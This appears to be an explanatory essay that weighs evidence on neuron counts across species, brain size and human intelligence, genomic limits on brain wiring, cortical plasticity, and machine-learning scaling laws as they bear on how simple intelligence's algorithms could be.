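The claim that humans have the most cortical neurons is hardest to check in whales and dolphins, where published counts differ by a factor of ten. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used the slice-based technique on ten long-finned pilot whales, a kind of large dolphin. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the human figure in the table, and concluded that neuron number does not explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales. A later study estimated 43.1 billion for the killer whale.

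Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such estimates are far too high. They cut the cortex from half the brain of one adult male minke whale into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each with the soup method, and doubled the total to get 3.2 billion. The rule for non-primates predicts 3.4 billion for a cortex of that mass, while the rule for primates predicts 35.9 billion. An earlier slice-based study estimated 12.8 billion for the same species.

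They explain the discrepancy by saying that the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Those researchers examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because small random samples give erratic results, not consistently high ones. If neurons were scattered at random, the chance error in a count of 215 would be about 7%. Clustering would increase the error, but hardly enough to quadruple the estimate. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 198 neurons per animal, and their estimates for all ten whales were above 29 billion. If the slice-based figures are wrong, something other than chance must have raised them.

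Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also argue that the soup method can't have lost many cells, because their count of non-neuronal cells roughly agrees with the earlier study's. This doesn't rule out a failure of the stain that identifies neurons. The cortex had over 130 billion non-neuronal cells, so if the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons (the difference between the two estimates), the non-neuronal count would have been less than 8% too high, which nobody would have noticed.

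The low figure has better evidence behind it. The same stain marked 54 billion neurons in the whale's cerebellum, about what related species would suggest, and the soup method has agreed with careful slice counting where researchers tried both. One whale is a very small sample, but individuals of a species rarely differ by a factor of four. However, an old direct count in the fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of cortex, and at that density the minke whale would have between 7 and 8 billion neurons in its cortex.

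The soup method has also given a high result. *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (a 2026 post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism) notes that Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 dissertation reported 11.8 billion cortical neurons in a short-finned pilot whale, about four times what the scaling rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel told the blog's author that the specimen had been in preservative for so long that its nuclei glowed on their own, which made it impossible to know what fraction were neurons. She hopes to count the neurons of a better-preserved beluga.

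For the minke whale, about 3 billion cortical neurons seems more likely than 12.8 billion. We don't yet know whether pilot whales and killer whales have more than humans, and a reliable count above 16 billion would disprove the claim that humans have the most. Neuron number could still matter in that case, because whale brains are built differently. Mortensen and colleagues note that one of the usual cortical layers is missing or barely developed, which changes how signals enter and leave the cortex. Minke whale neurons also have shorter and less branched dendrites than those of giraffes, and they may use much of their energy to produce heat. A whale neuron could therefore contribute less to thinking than a human one.

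### Clever birds and insects

Birds show how misleading brain size can be when neuron density varies. A raven's brain weighs around 15 grams, about a hundredth as much as a human's, yet its pallium, the region corresponding to the mammalian cortex, has over a billion neurons. Parrots and songbirds pack their neurons more densely than mammals do. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues put macaws in the same range as macaques, baboons and elephants, so clever birds fit the rule that more neurons help, even though their brains are small.

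They don't fit the second rule perfectly either. Ravens do about as well as chimpanzees in some laboratory tests of self-control and planning, although chimpanzees have roughly five times as many cortical neurons. Either the extra neurons make little difference on those tests, or each neuron contributes more in a bird's brain.

Honeybees are a more extreme case. With about a million neurons, a bee can find its way home from several kilometres away and tell other bees where food is by dancing. Experimenters have also trained bees to choose a pattern that matches one they have just seen. The human cortex has some 16,000 times as many neurons, so skills that look sophisticated don't always need a large number. However, a bee's circuits evolved for a fairly narrow set of problems, while a person can learn things as different as flying a helicopter and reading Sanskrit. This is roughly what we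 would expect from the compensation claim if specialised wiring helps a small brain and general learning needs a large one. But nobody knows whether the bee's learning algorithm is simpler or more complicated than the human one.

All these comparisons also assume that species can be ranked by ability, which is doubtful. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a review of differences between mammal brains, cautions against describing large-brained primates as uniformly "more intelligent". An animal's test score depends on its senses, body and motivation as well as its reasoning. Whales would fail many tests designed for apes because they have no hands, however capable their brains were.

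### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids many of these problems, because their brains share nearly the same design and they can take the same tests. But researchers can't count the neurons of a living person, so they measure brain volume with scans instead.

The first such study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence among 40 students. Correlations run from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for, so by this result brain volume would account for about a quarter of the differences in intelligence. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined the results for roughly 7,000 to 8,000 people (later accounts differ on the total) and arrived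 at 0.24. They also found that the average correlation was 0.30 in published studies and 0.17 in unpublished ones, a sign that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results.

*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) avoided that bias by registering its plan in advance and analysing a single group of 13,608 adults from the UK Biobank health study. It controlled for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry, since tall or wealthy people might have larger brains and higher scores for unrelated reasons. Brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test and 0.12 with years of education.

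The reasoning test was crude. Participants had two minutes to answer 13 questions, and their scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. An unreliable test makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. Correcting for a reliability of about 0.65 would raise the correlation from 0.19 to around 0.24, the same as in the 2015 analysis.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, later expanded the analysis to more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. They tried many ways of selecting and combining the studies, and even the most extreme choices gave correlations between 0.10 and 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes another UK Biobank analysis, which found 0.276.

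| Study | People | Correlation with test scores | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2015 | roughly 7,000 to 8,000 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 96% |
| UK Biobank, later analysis | 18,426 | 0.276 | 92% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 94% |

With a correlation of 0.24, people score on average 3.6 IQ points above the mean if their brains are larger than about 84% of other people's. This difference is real but far too small to predict how any one person will do. Men's brains are substantially larger on average than women's, yet men and women differ very little or not at all in average intelligence.

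Some researchers have used genetics to test whether larger brains cause higher scores. People inherit gene variants largely by chance, so variants associated with larger brains provide a rough natural experiment. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* reports evidence from this method that greater brain volume raises cognitive ability, although estimates of the effect varied considerably between variants. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* finds evidence of influence in both directions. The method assumes that the variants affect ability only through brain size, which is hard to guarantee because many genes affect the brain in several ways.

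We can infer little about neuron number from these results. As Goriely pointed out, a heavier brain doesn't always have more neurons. If volume is a poor measure of neuron number, the true relationship between neurons and ability could be stronger than 0.24, or absent. Brain size also varies much less among people than between species, so a weak relationship among people is compatible with a large effect between a chimpanzee's 6 or 7 billion cortical neurons and a human's 16 billion.

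### Living without a cerebellum or half the cortex

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and may be living with about a fifth of the usual number of neurons. They usually learn to walk and speak late, and many remain unsteady or slur their words. Some have mild to severe learning difficulties. Yet several have grown up to hold conversations, work and raise families, and one woman in China found out about her condition only at 24, after going to hospital with dizziness.

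Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum in children with severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. Afterwards the children have a weak arm and hand on the side opposite the surgery and are blind in half of the visual field. Most can walk, and many regain or develop language, especially if the operation takes place early. Their intelligence varies widely and depends partly on the damage the disease had already done. Half the cortex has around 8 billion neurons, which is less than a tenth of the brain's total but a much greater share of the neurons that matter for language and reasoning.

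Such a case shows at most that the neurons a person still has are enough for what that person can do. It doesn't show that human-level thought needs only 17 billion neurons, or only half a cortex. The true minimum could be much lower, because a surviving hemisphere may have neurons to spare. The person may also fall short of typical human performance in ways that an ordinary conversation doesn't reveal, and doctors are more likely to publish a case when the patient does surprisingly well. The number of remaining neurons is also a guess, because scans measure volume, not neuron count, and a brain that developed without one part may have grown differently elsewhere.

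The effects of brain damage also depend on age and location. A small stroke in the left hemisphere can leave an adult unable to speak, although it destroys far fewer neurons than an operation that a young child largely recovers from. In the child, other areas can still learn to do the missing area's work. This suggests that much of the cortex can learn a variety of tasks, which fits a general learning algorithm better than a separate built-in program for every skill. But this flexibility has limits, since the child usually still has a weak hand and cannot see half of the visual field.

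### How much of the work culture did

Neuron counts don't measure what people learn from each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that culture accounts for a large part of human ability. The hominid brain had essentially finished growing before language and farming appeared, so most of what people have achieved since must come from new ways of using the same brain, which they learned and passed on.

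Herculano-Houzel agrees with much of this. She estimates from the size of fossil skulls that humans have had about 16 billion cortical neurons for at least 200,000 years, but building, writing and science are far more recent. She sums this up as "capabilities are not abilities". A newborn has the neurons but needs years of learning to turn them into skills, and a society that stopped teaching could lose its knowledge within a generation.

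Dennett's argument is convincing for farming, writing and science, which archaeologists can date. It is weaker for language, because speech leaves no fossils and estimates of its age differ by hundreds of thousands of years. If some form of language is much older than the argument assumes, it could have developed while human brains were still getting larger, and each could have contributed to the other.

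Even if the argument's dates are right, its conclusion may not follow, because a large brain may have been necessary for culture but not sufficient. Chimpanzees learn from each other how to crack nuts and fish for termites, but their techniques hardly accumulate from one generation to the next. Learning a language and remembering hundreds of techniques may need more neurons than a chimpanzee has. If so, brain growth made culture possible, and farming came much later for other reasons, such as climate or the number of people sharing ideas.

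In Herculano-Houzel's account, technology and the number of neurons influenced each other. She calculates that both rodent and primate brains use about six kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or 516 for a human brain. On the raw diet of other primates, our ancestors would have had to spend almost nine and a half hours a day finding and eating food. She argues that they escaped this limit by cutting and pounding food with stone tools, starting about three million years ago, and later by cooking it. If so, some technology came before much of the growth in neurons and helped supply the energy for it. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* likewise describes brain evolution as a set of cycles that reinforced each other, some within an individual's life and others across generations.

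Brain size and culture probably both mattered, and the evidence doesn't show in what proportion. But the argument for culture affects what we can infer about machines from a brain's neuron count. A modern adult's abilities depend on their own brain and on the discoveries of many earlier people, passed on through speech, books and schools. People with roughly as many neurons as we have lived by hunting and gathering for most of the last 200,000 years. Tomasik makes a related point about machine learning, where in his experience the data matters more than the algorithm. A machine with a brain's resources and a suitable learning algorithm would still need something to learn from.

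## Genes and brain development: how simple the brain's algorithms could be

Genetics offers some of the most direct evidence on how complicated that learning algorithm would have to be. Everything a brain starts with, including its rules for learning, has to develop from a fertilised egg, whose DNA holds a limited amount of information.

### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds this up to a gigabyte and compares it with the information needed to list all the brain's connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, not counting the strength of each connection.

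A more efficient list wouldn't fit in the genome either. *Lost in translation* cites an estimate of one bit per synapse, which it describes as implausibly low. Even that comes to 10^14 bits, more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

Very small animals don't have this shortage. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every individual of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of which neurons connect would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds around 200 million bits. The human genome is about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

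Human genes must therefore specify general rules for wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid, and it is the same length for a billion neurons as for a hundred. This may explain how mammals with similar amounts of DNA can have such different brains. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, around a thousandth of the human number, but its genome is nearly as large as ours. Genome length is a crude measure of useful information, since one lungfish species has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person. Still, the comparison suggests that evolution could add neurons without adding many instructions.

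Chance and learning can supply the remaining detail. If each neuron connects to a random tenth or so of its neighbours, much of the resulting pattern may not matter. Experience can also provide a lot of information. Storing one bit in each of 150 trillion synapses over 30 years would require about 160,000 bits a second, which is plausible for a brain that receives signals from about a million cells in each eye.

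The rules could still be complex. The genome's 750 megabytes would fill about 19 million lines of a computer program, at 40 characters per line. The brain's share must be much smaller, because a lot of DNA has no known function and much of the rest builds other organs, but nobody knows how much smaller.

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen tries to narrow the figure by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of those bits concern the brain. That half is equivalent to 25 million English words, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. A group of specialists might be able to understand that much between them. But half is a guess, and probably too high, because many genetic differences have no effect. The calculation also counts only changes since our last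 common ancestor. The complete algorithm could be much longer, because what the two species share could include most of what makes intelligence possible.

### What the cell adds

A biological objection to treating the genome as the brain's full description is that DNA does nothing by itself. A living cell has to read it, and the result depends on how proteins fold, move and react with each other. Similarly, a ten-line computer program can depend on a huge library of other software, and its length is then a poor measure of how complicated the whole system is.

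The objection doesn't show that a complete list of connections is there from the start. The basic chemistry is the same in worms and people, so it can't contain a wiring diagram for the human brain, and the proteins in the egg are themselves products of genes. But the objection matters to a programmer who wants to copy brain development, because applying the laws of chemistry to every molecule in a growing embryo would take an enormous amount of computing, even though the laws are short to write down. The programmer would need rules that produce suitable wiring without simulating the molecules.

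### Compressing a network's starting weights

Zador argues that genes supply much more than a procedure for learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so they have little time to learn from examples. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. An animal that performs well at birth is more likely to survive long enough to reproduce, so evolution favours built-in ability when the environment is stable enough.

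This makes the shortage of space more serious, because the genome has to encode useful behaviour as well as a way of learning. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it might be an advantage, because rules general enough to fit in the genome may also work better in new situations.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can fit through such a bottleneck by using a small artificial neural network as the genome of a much larger one that performs a task. Each unit in the task network has a label made of binary digits, which represent the molecular tags that help real neurons find partners. The genome network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units builds the whole task network.

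The researchers first trained the task network briefly. They then trained the genome network to reproduce its weights as closely as possible, rebuilt the task network from this approximation, and repeated the cycle (500 times for recognising handwritten digits). The table shows how well the rebuilt networks performed before any further training. A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either task.

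| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, fewer than 2,000 numbers replaced about 636,000. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome network had captured where the weights belonged as well as their typical sizes. A network for the video game BeamRider performed nearly as well after about 3,500-fold compression.

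In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often led to odd solutions, such as the cheetah gliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally from the start, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions.

Other results fit it less well. The photograph network started with a higher score but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had already reached that score. Starting with the compressed digit network slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing. But compression did preserve something general in the photograph network, which learned to read house numbers as quickly from the compressed weights as from a full copy.

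The experiments show that a short description is enough to build a network that already performs well, but not that it's enough to build a human brain. The 3,500-fold compression is far less than the factor of 600,000 in Zador's calculation, although Shuvaev and colleagues expect their method to compress larger networks more. They also passed what each trained network had learned directly back into its genome, which they acknowledge natural evolution can't do. The compressed descriptions were short, but they contained knowledge about particular tasks rather than a general learning algorithm.

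### One procedure for the whole cortex

The best evidence for a general learning algorithm comes from the cerebral cortex. Its layered structure is broadly similar throughout, and Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas are wired in much the same way. Researchers have long speculated that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. According to Tomasik, the engineer Jeff Hawkins and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, among others, think the brain may have a single fundamental algorithm for intelligence.

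In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) tested what auditory cortex does when it receives signals from the eyes. They removed the normal input to the auditory cortex's relay station in newborn ferrets. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the relay instead, and it passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to similar angles sit together in an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed such a map too. Its neurons were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was less regular and had a quarter as many pinwheels, the points around which neurons for all the different angles are arranged.

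The incoming signals also changed the connections within the cortex. The team injected a tracer and counted the clusters of cells connected to the injection site, finding an average of 12 in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, but 4 in normal auditory cortex.

In a related experiment, rewired ferrets could also use these signals. When only the rewired pathway could detect a light, they responded to it as a light, not a sound. They mostly lost this ability after researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

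Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that this does not prove that cortex can take on any function. The behavioural test required the ferrets to detect a light, which is much simpler than recognising the angle of a line. The visual and auditory areas also start with a similar basic structure, and nobody knows what would have happened if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex.

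This is a good objection to an all-purpose cortex, but much of the case for a shared procedure still stands. Makin and Krakauer themselves favour the explanation that the main sensory areas perform similar operations whatever sense the input comes from. If so, one fairly simple procedure could account for a lot of perception. The experiment provides much less evidence about planning or reasoning.

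### Visual cortex in blind people

In people who have been blind from an early age, parts of the visual cortex become active when they read braille or listen to speech. Some of this activity seems to help them read and use language. In one experiment, disrupting the back of the brain with magnetic pulses doubled the number of braille reading errors. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes another experiment, in which such pulses made it harder for people born blind to come up with suitable verbs.

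Makin and Krakauer urge caution about the magnetic experiments because the pulses can also affect other regions. In the braille experiment, disrupting the visual cortex did more harm than disrupting the area that normally handles touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex only assisted the touch area.

Many visual areas also keep their usual function in blind people and change only the sense they rely on. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* reports that an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Some of these areas already respond weakly to other senses in sighted people, so blindness may strengthen existing connections without giving the areas a new function. Children who had cataracts removed as late as age 12 could see some things immediately and were fooled by some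 common visual illusions, so their visual cortex evidently hadn't lost its original function.

Other findings suggest more flexibility. Duymuş, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, report that the visual cortex in blind people becomes a multiple-demand region, one that is active in many kinds of difficult task. They did not find the same in the auditory cortex of deaf people, so this flexibility doesn't apply equally to all sensory areas.

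Reading is a clearer case of learning, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, an area that responds to written words in literate adults responds to faces in adults who can't read. In schoolchildren, areas that had responded to pictures of tools or limbs began responding to words as the children's reading improved. The review's explanation is that learning to read uses areas already good at analysing combinations of shapes.

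Children who recover language after losing the left half of the cortex may also be strengthening an existing ability rather than learning language with uncommitted tissue. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right half already takes part in language in most people. Together, the results suggest that cortical areas share ways of learning but start with different connections and strengths, which limit what each can take over.

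### Specialised structures and built-in computations

Even if the cortex were completely uniform, it would be only one part of the brain. Tomasik mentions other parts, including the basal ganglia, which help animals learn from rewards, and the amygdala, which is involved in fear. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Nielsen quotes, pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures. He concluded that intelligence comes from this diversity rather than from any single principle.

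Nielsen replies that different structures can still follow common principles, just as planets and comets move differently under the same law of gravity. That is possible, but it needs evidence in each case. For example, a programmer who knew the cortex's learning algorithm would still have to decide what counts as a reward, and how the brain determines this could be complicated.

The linguist Noam Chomsky goes further and questions whether general learning explains much of what brains do. Tomasik quotes him on the work of the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel, who argues that neuroscientists should first ask what an animal's brain has to compute. An ant can follow a winding path while looking for food and then walk straight home, which requires keeping a running total of the distance and direction of each part of the journey. Bees perform similar calculations using the position of the sun.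 Chomsky and Gallistel believe that human thought also relies on built-in computations, and that researchers have overlooked them by concentrating on learned associations.

This is convincing for insect navigation but much less so for human thought in general. People can learn advanced mathematics and programming, which didn't exist when the human brain evolved. Language is harder to judge, because all human societies have it and children learn it easily, but this fits either specialised circuits for grammar or a general learning ability that developed alongside social behaviour.

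The genome calculation can't settle the dispute, because the human genome has room for thousands of small specialised circuits as well as a general way of learning. A table of the worm's entire wiring takes 90,000 bits, and the human genome could hold more than 60,000 tables of that size.

The brain probably combines innate structure with learning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain neurons quickly begin to respond to particular places. Zador describes the tendency to form this map of places as innate, while the places on it depend on where the rat goes. A simple learning rule could be enough to fill in the map because evolution has already provided the structure. The brain's algorithm therefore looks simpler if we count only the learning rule and leave out the structure that helps it work.

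### Short descriptions that are hard to find

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain would have "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The evidence for innate structure suggests that the brain has more mechanism than Turing hoped, and even a small mechanism could be hard to discover.

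The number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit. There are about 2 × 10^90 strings of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though 300 bits encode only about 38 characters of ordinary text. Nobody could find a particular program of that length by testing programs at random. A practical search needs some way to recognise partial success and improve on it.

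Evolution could work out all the brain's details automatically because slightly better brains could help animals leave more offspring. It still took hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's account, countless quadrillions of individuals. Tomasik suspects that any elegant method of doing this automatically would also need a huge amount of computing.

Human researchers may be able to search much more efficiently than evolution did. They can study brains, reason about why a design failed, and use training methods that calculate how to improve millions of parameters at once. The amount of searching evolution did is therefore not the minimum required to find an equally good design. But a small genome is no reason to expect a quick search, because it contains the result of evolution's search without a record of the failed attempts.

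Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program of a thousand lines or fewer that implements artificial intelligence. He still thinks researchers should act as though a simple algorithm exists, because optimists are more likely to try new ideas. In support, he cites cases such as Newton's law of gravity, which explained many motions that had once seemed unrelated. Such cases show that a complicated phenomenon can have a simple explanation, but they are selected from science's successes, so we can't use them to estimate how likely intelligence is to have one.

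Even if the brain's learning algorithm is short, the skills it produces could be intricate, as they are in artificial networks. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction fits in a sentence and contains no strategy. A person's knowledge of a language or of chess comes largely from experience, so the size of the genome doesn't limit how intricate that knowledge can become.

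## Machine-learning experiments that trade scale for built-in structure

Researchers routinely make an artificial network ten times larger while keeping its learning rules and training data the same, which nobody can do with an animal's brain. They can train two network designs on the same examples, then measure how much larger one must be, or how many more examples it needs, to perform as well as the other.

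### A plain network learns to recognise pictures

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising pictures, reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. A multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of layered network, lacks this built-in structure. Each unit in its first layer receives the whole picture as one long list of numbers. The network would learn equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, because nothing in its design specifies which pixels are neighbours.

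*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) compares plain networks of this kind, trained on standard sets of labelled pictures, with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The table shows the share of test pictures that each network classified correctly. "Altered copies" are flipped, cropped and blended versions of the training pictures. "Extra pictures" are about 12 million other pictures, in 11,000 categories, that one plain network trained on first.

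| Network and training | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ImageNet (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, original pictures only | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| Plain, with altered copies | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Plain, with altered copies and extra pictures | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18, with altered copies | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

With the extra images, the plain network overtook ResNet18 on the two easier datasets but stayed far behind on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised its ImageNet score to 51.5%, which suggests that it had trouble with off-centre objects. Part of the remaining gap may be due to image resolution rather than structure, because the plain network used images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and ResNet18 did not.

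To catch up, the plain network used 124 million parameters, about ten times as many as ResNet18, and 12 million extra training pictures, 240 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. ResNet18 would very probably have improved too if it had trained on the extra pictures. The comparison therefore shows that scale can make up for missing structure on some tests, but not that the structure stops being useful.

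Scale alone wasn't enough either. A plain network trained on the 12 million pictures without altered copies reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than one trained with altered copies but no extra pictures. Altered copies teach a network that a cat shifted to the left is still a cat, which a convolutional network largely has built in. Researchers who knew which changes don't matter had therefore put some of the missing structure back through the training data.

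### How error falls with scale

Experiments of this kind usually follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and training. A widely used form is

L(N, D) = L∞ + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers choose A, B, α and β to fit their measurements, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly extra resources pay off.

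For the plain networks, Bachmann's group found an exponent of about 1 for parameters and 0.35 for data. Suppose such a network misclassifies 30% of pictures, with 10 points of that error unavoidable, 10 due to too few parameters, and 10 due to too little data. Ten times the parameters would cut the parameter share from 10 points to 1, lowering the total error to 21%. Ten times the data would cut the data share only to about 4.5 points, because 10^0.35 is about 2.2, and the total error would be 24.5%. Doing both would lower it to 15.5%.

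Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a developer with more compute has to decide how to divide it between the two. Bachmann and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times the compute on a plain network is to have about 2.2 times as many parameters and 4.5 times as many examples. For transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the best split is about 3.2 times as many of each. A plain network needs a larger share of the compute for examples because it has to learn from them what a more structured network starts with. Even with the best split, ten times the compute removed only 24% to 55% of the avoidable error, depending on the test.

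Language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text, improve even more slowly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a compute exponent of 0.093 in small transformers. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable prediction error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. They cite a 2022 study that used different data and found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the error would take about 90 times the compute.

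The best-known early scaling laws for language models date from 2020, when researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute to add parameters. In 2022 a team at DeepMind concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 recommendation to small test models, parameters left out of the count, and a training setting that stayed fixed as the models grew.

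According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers now deliberately train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the 2022 advice implies, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) is one attempt to revise the formula itself to cover cases where data run short and a network starts to memorise its examples.

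Researchers still disagree about why the scaling laws hold. A common suggestion is that they reflect statistical patterns in natural data. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar laws in transformers trained to predict random walks between connected points, even though the data had no such patterns. Without an agreed explanation, applying the exponents to a learner as different as a brain is risky.

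### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. If computing power were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computing power becomes available, and general methods can use it.

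The image experiments support part of Sutton's argument. A plain network matched a specialised one on two tests, but it needed far more data and some human knowledge. Vision transformers are a better example for him because they have less built-in structure than convolutional networks but outperform them at very large scale. Bachmann's group notes that this took billions of labelled images and thousands of specialised processors.

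Physics allows a stricter test, because some of the built-in structure is exactly true. If a molecule rotates, the forces between its atoms rotate with it. Researchers can build this rule, called equivariance, into a network's design or let the network learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks with different amounts of this structure on up to 34 million molecular examples. The more structured designs had better scaling exponents, so their advantage grew with scale. This held whether the researchers measured operations or hours of training time, which matters because structured designs often use the hardware less efficiently. Rewarding an ordinary network for respecting the rule didn't bring the same benefit.

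If scale always made built-in knowledge unnecessary, we would expect the opposite result. An earlier experiment on colliding objects had more mixed results. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) found that an unstructured network could use data as efficiently as a structured one if it trained for long enough on rotated copies of the training data. But the structured network still did better at every compute budget they tried.

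Newer work on molecules is more favourable to Sutton. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026), large networks without built-in rotational symmetry matched the accuracy and speed of leading structured ones. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had used a fairly basic unstructured network, which may explain some of the disagreement. But in the 2026 study, networks that predicted forces directly, without ensuring that energy was conserved, often did worse in practical simulations even when their test scores were equal or better.

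Built-in structure usually requires extra computing, so its benefits have to be weighed against that computing in each case. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, recommends comparing each design at its own best combination of size, data and settings. Comparing networks with equal numbers of parameters can favour whichever design happens to suit that number.

Useful structure can also be very small. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million parameters. They replaced the simple function inside each unit with curves tuned to one kind of text, then trained new models from scratch with those curves frozen. The curves consisted of only 128 numbers, but they improved results on all seven collections of text, computer code and mathematics.

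The improvements didn't always carry over. Curves tuned on ordinary language did about as well on mathematics as the standard functions, but curves tuned on mathematics made the models worse at language. Curves tuned on scrambled text did very poorly, so the useful curves had captured something about word order. Nobody has shown that the benefit persists in large models. The result illustrates how a genome could make some kinds of learning easier without using much space.

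### How quickly methods improve

Better methods have quickly reduced the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They would have helped little if size could easily replace method. Estimates of the rate of decline vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used three families of models, each trained with one method, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed any further improvement in leading models to better methods and data. From this, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

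The calculation is very sensitive to the estimate for compute alone. Each family contained only four models, and using the LLaMA 3.1 family by itself gives a twentyfold fall instead of a sixfold one. The full range is from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

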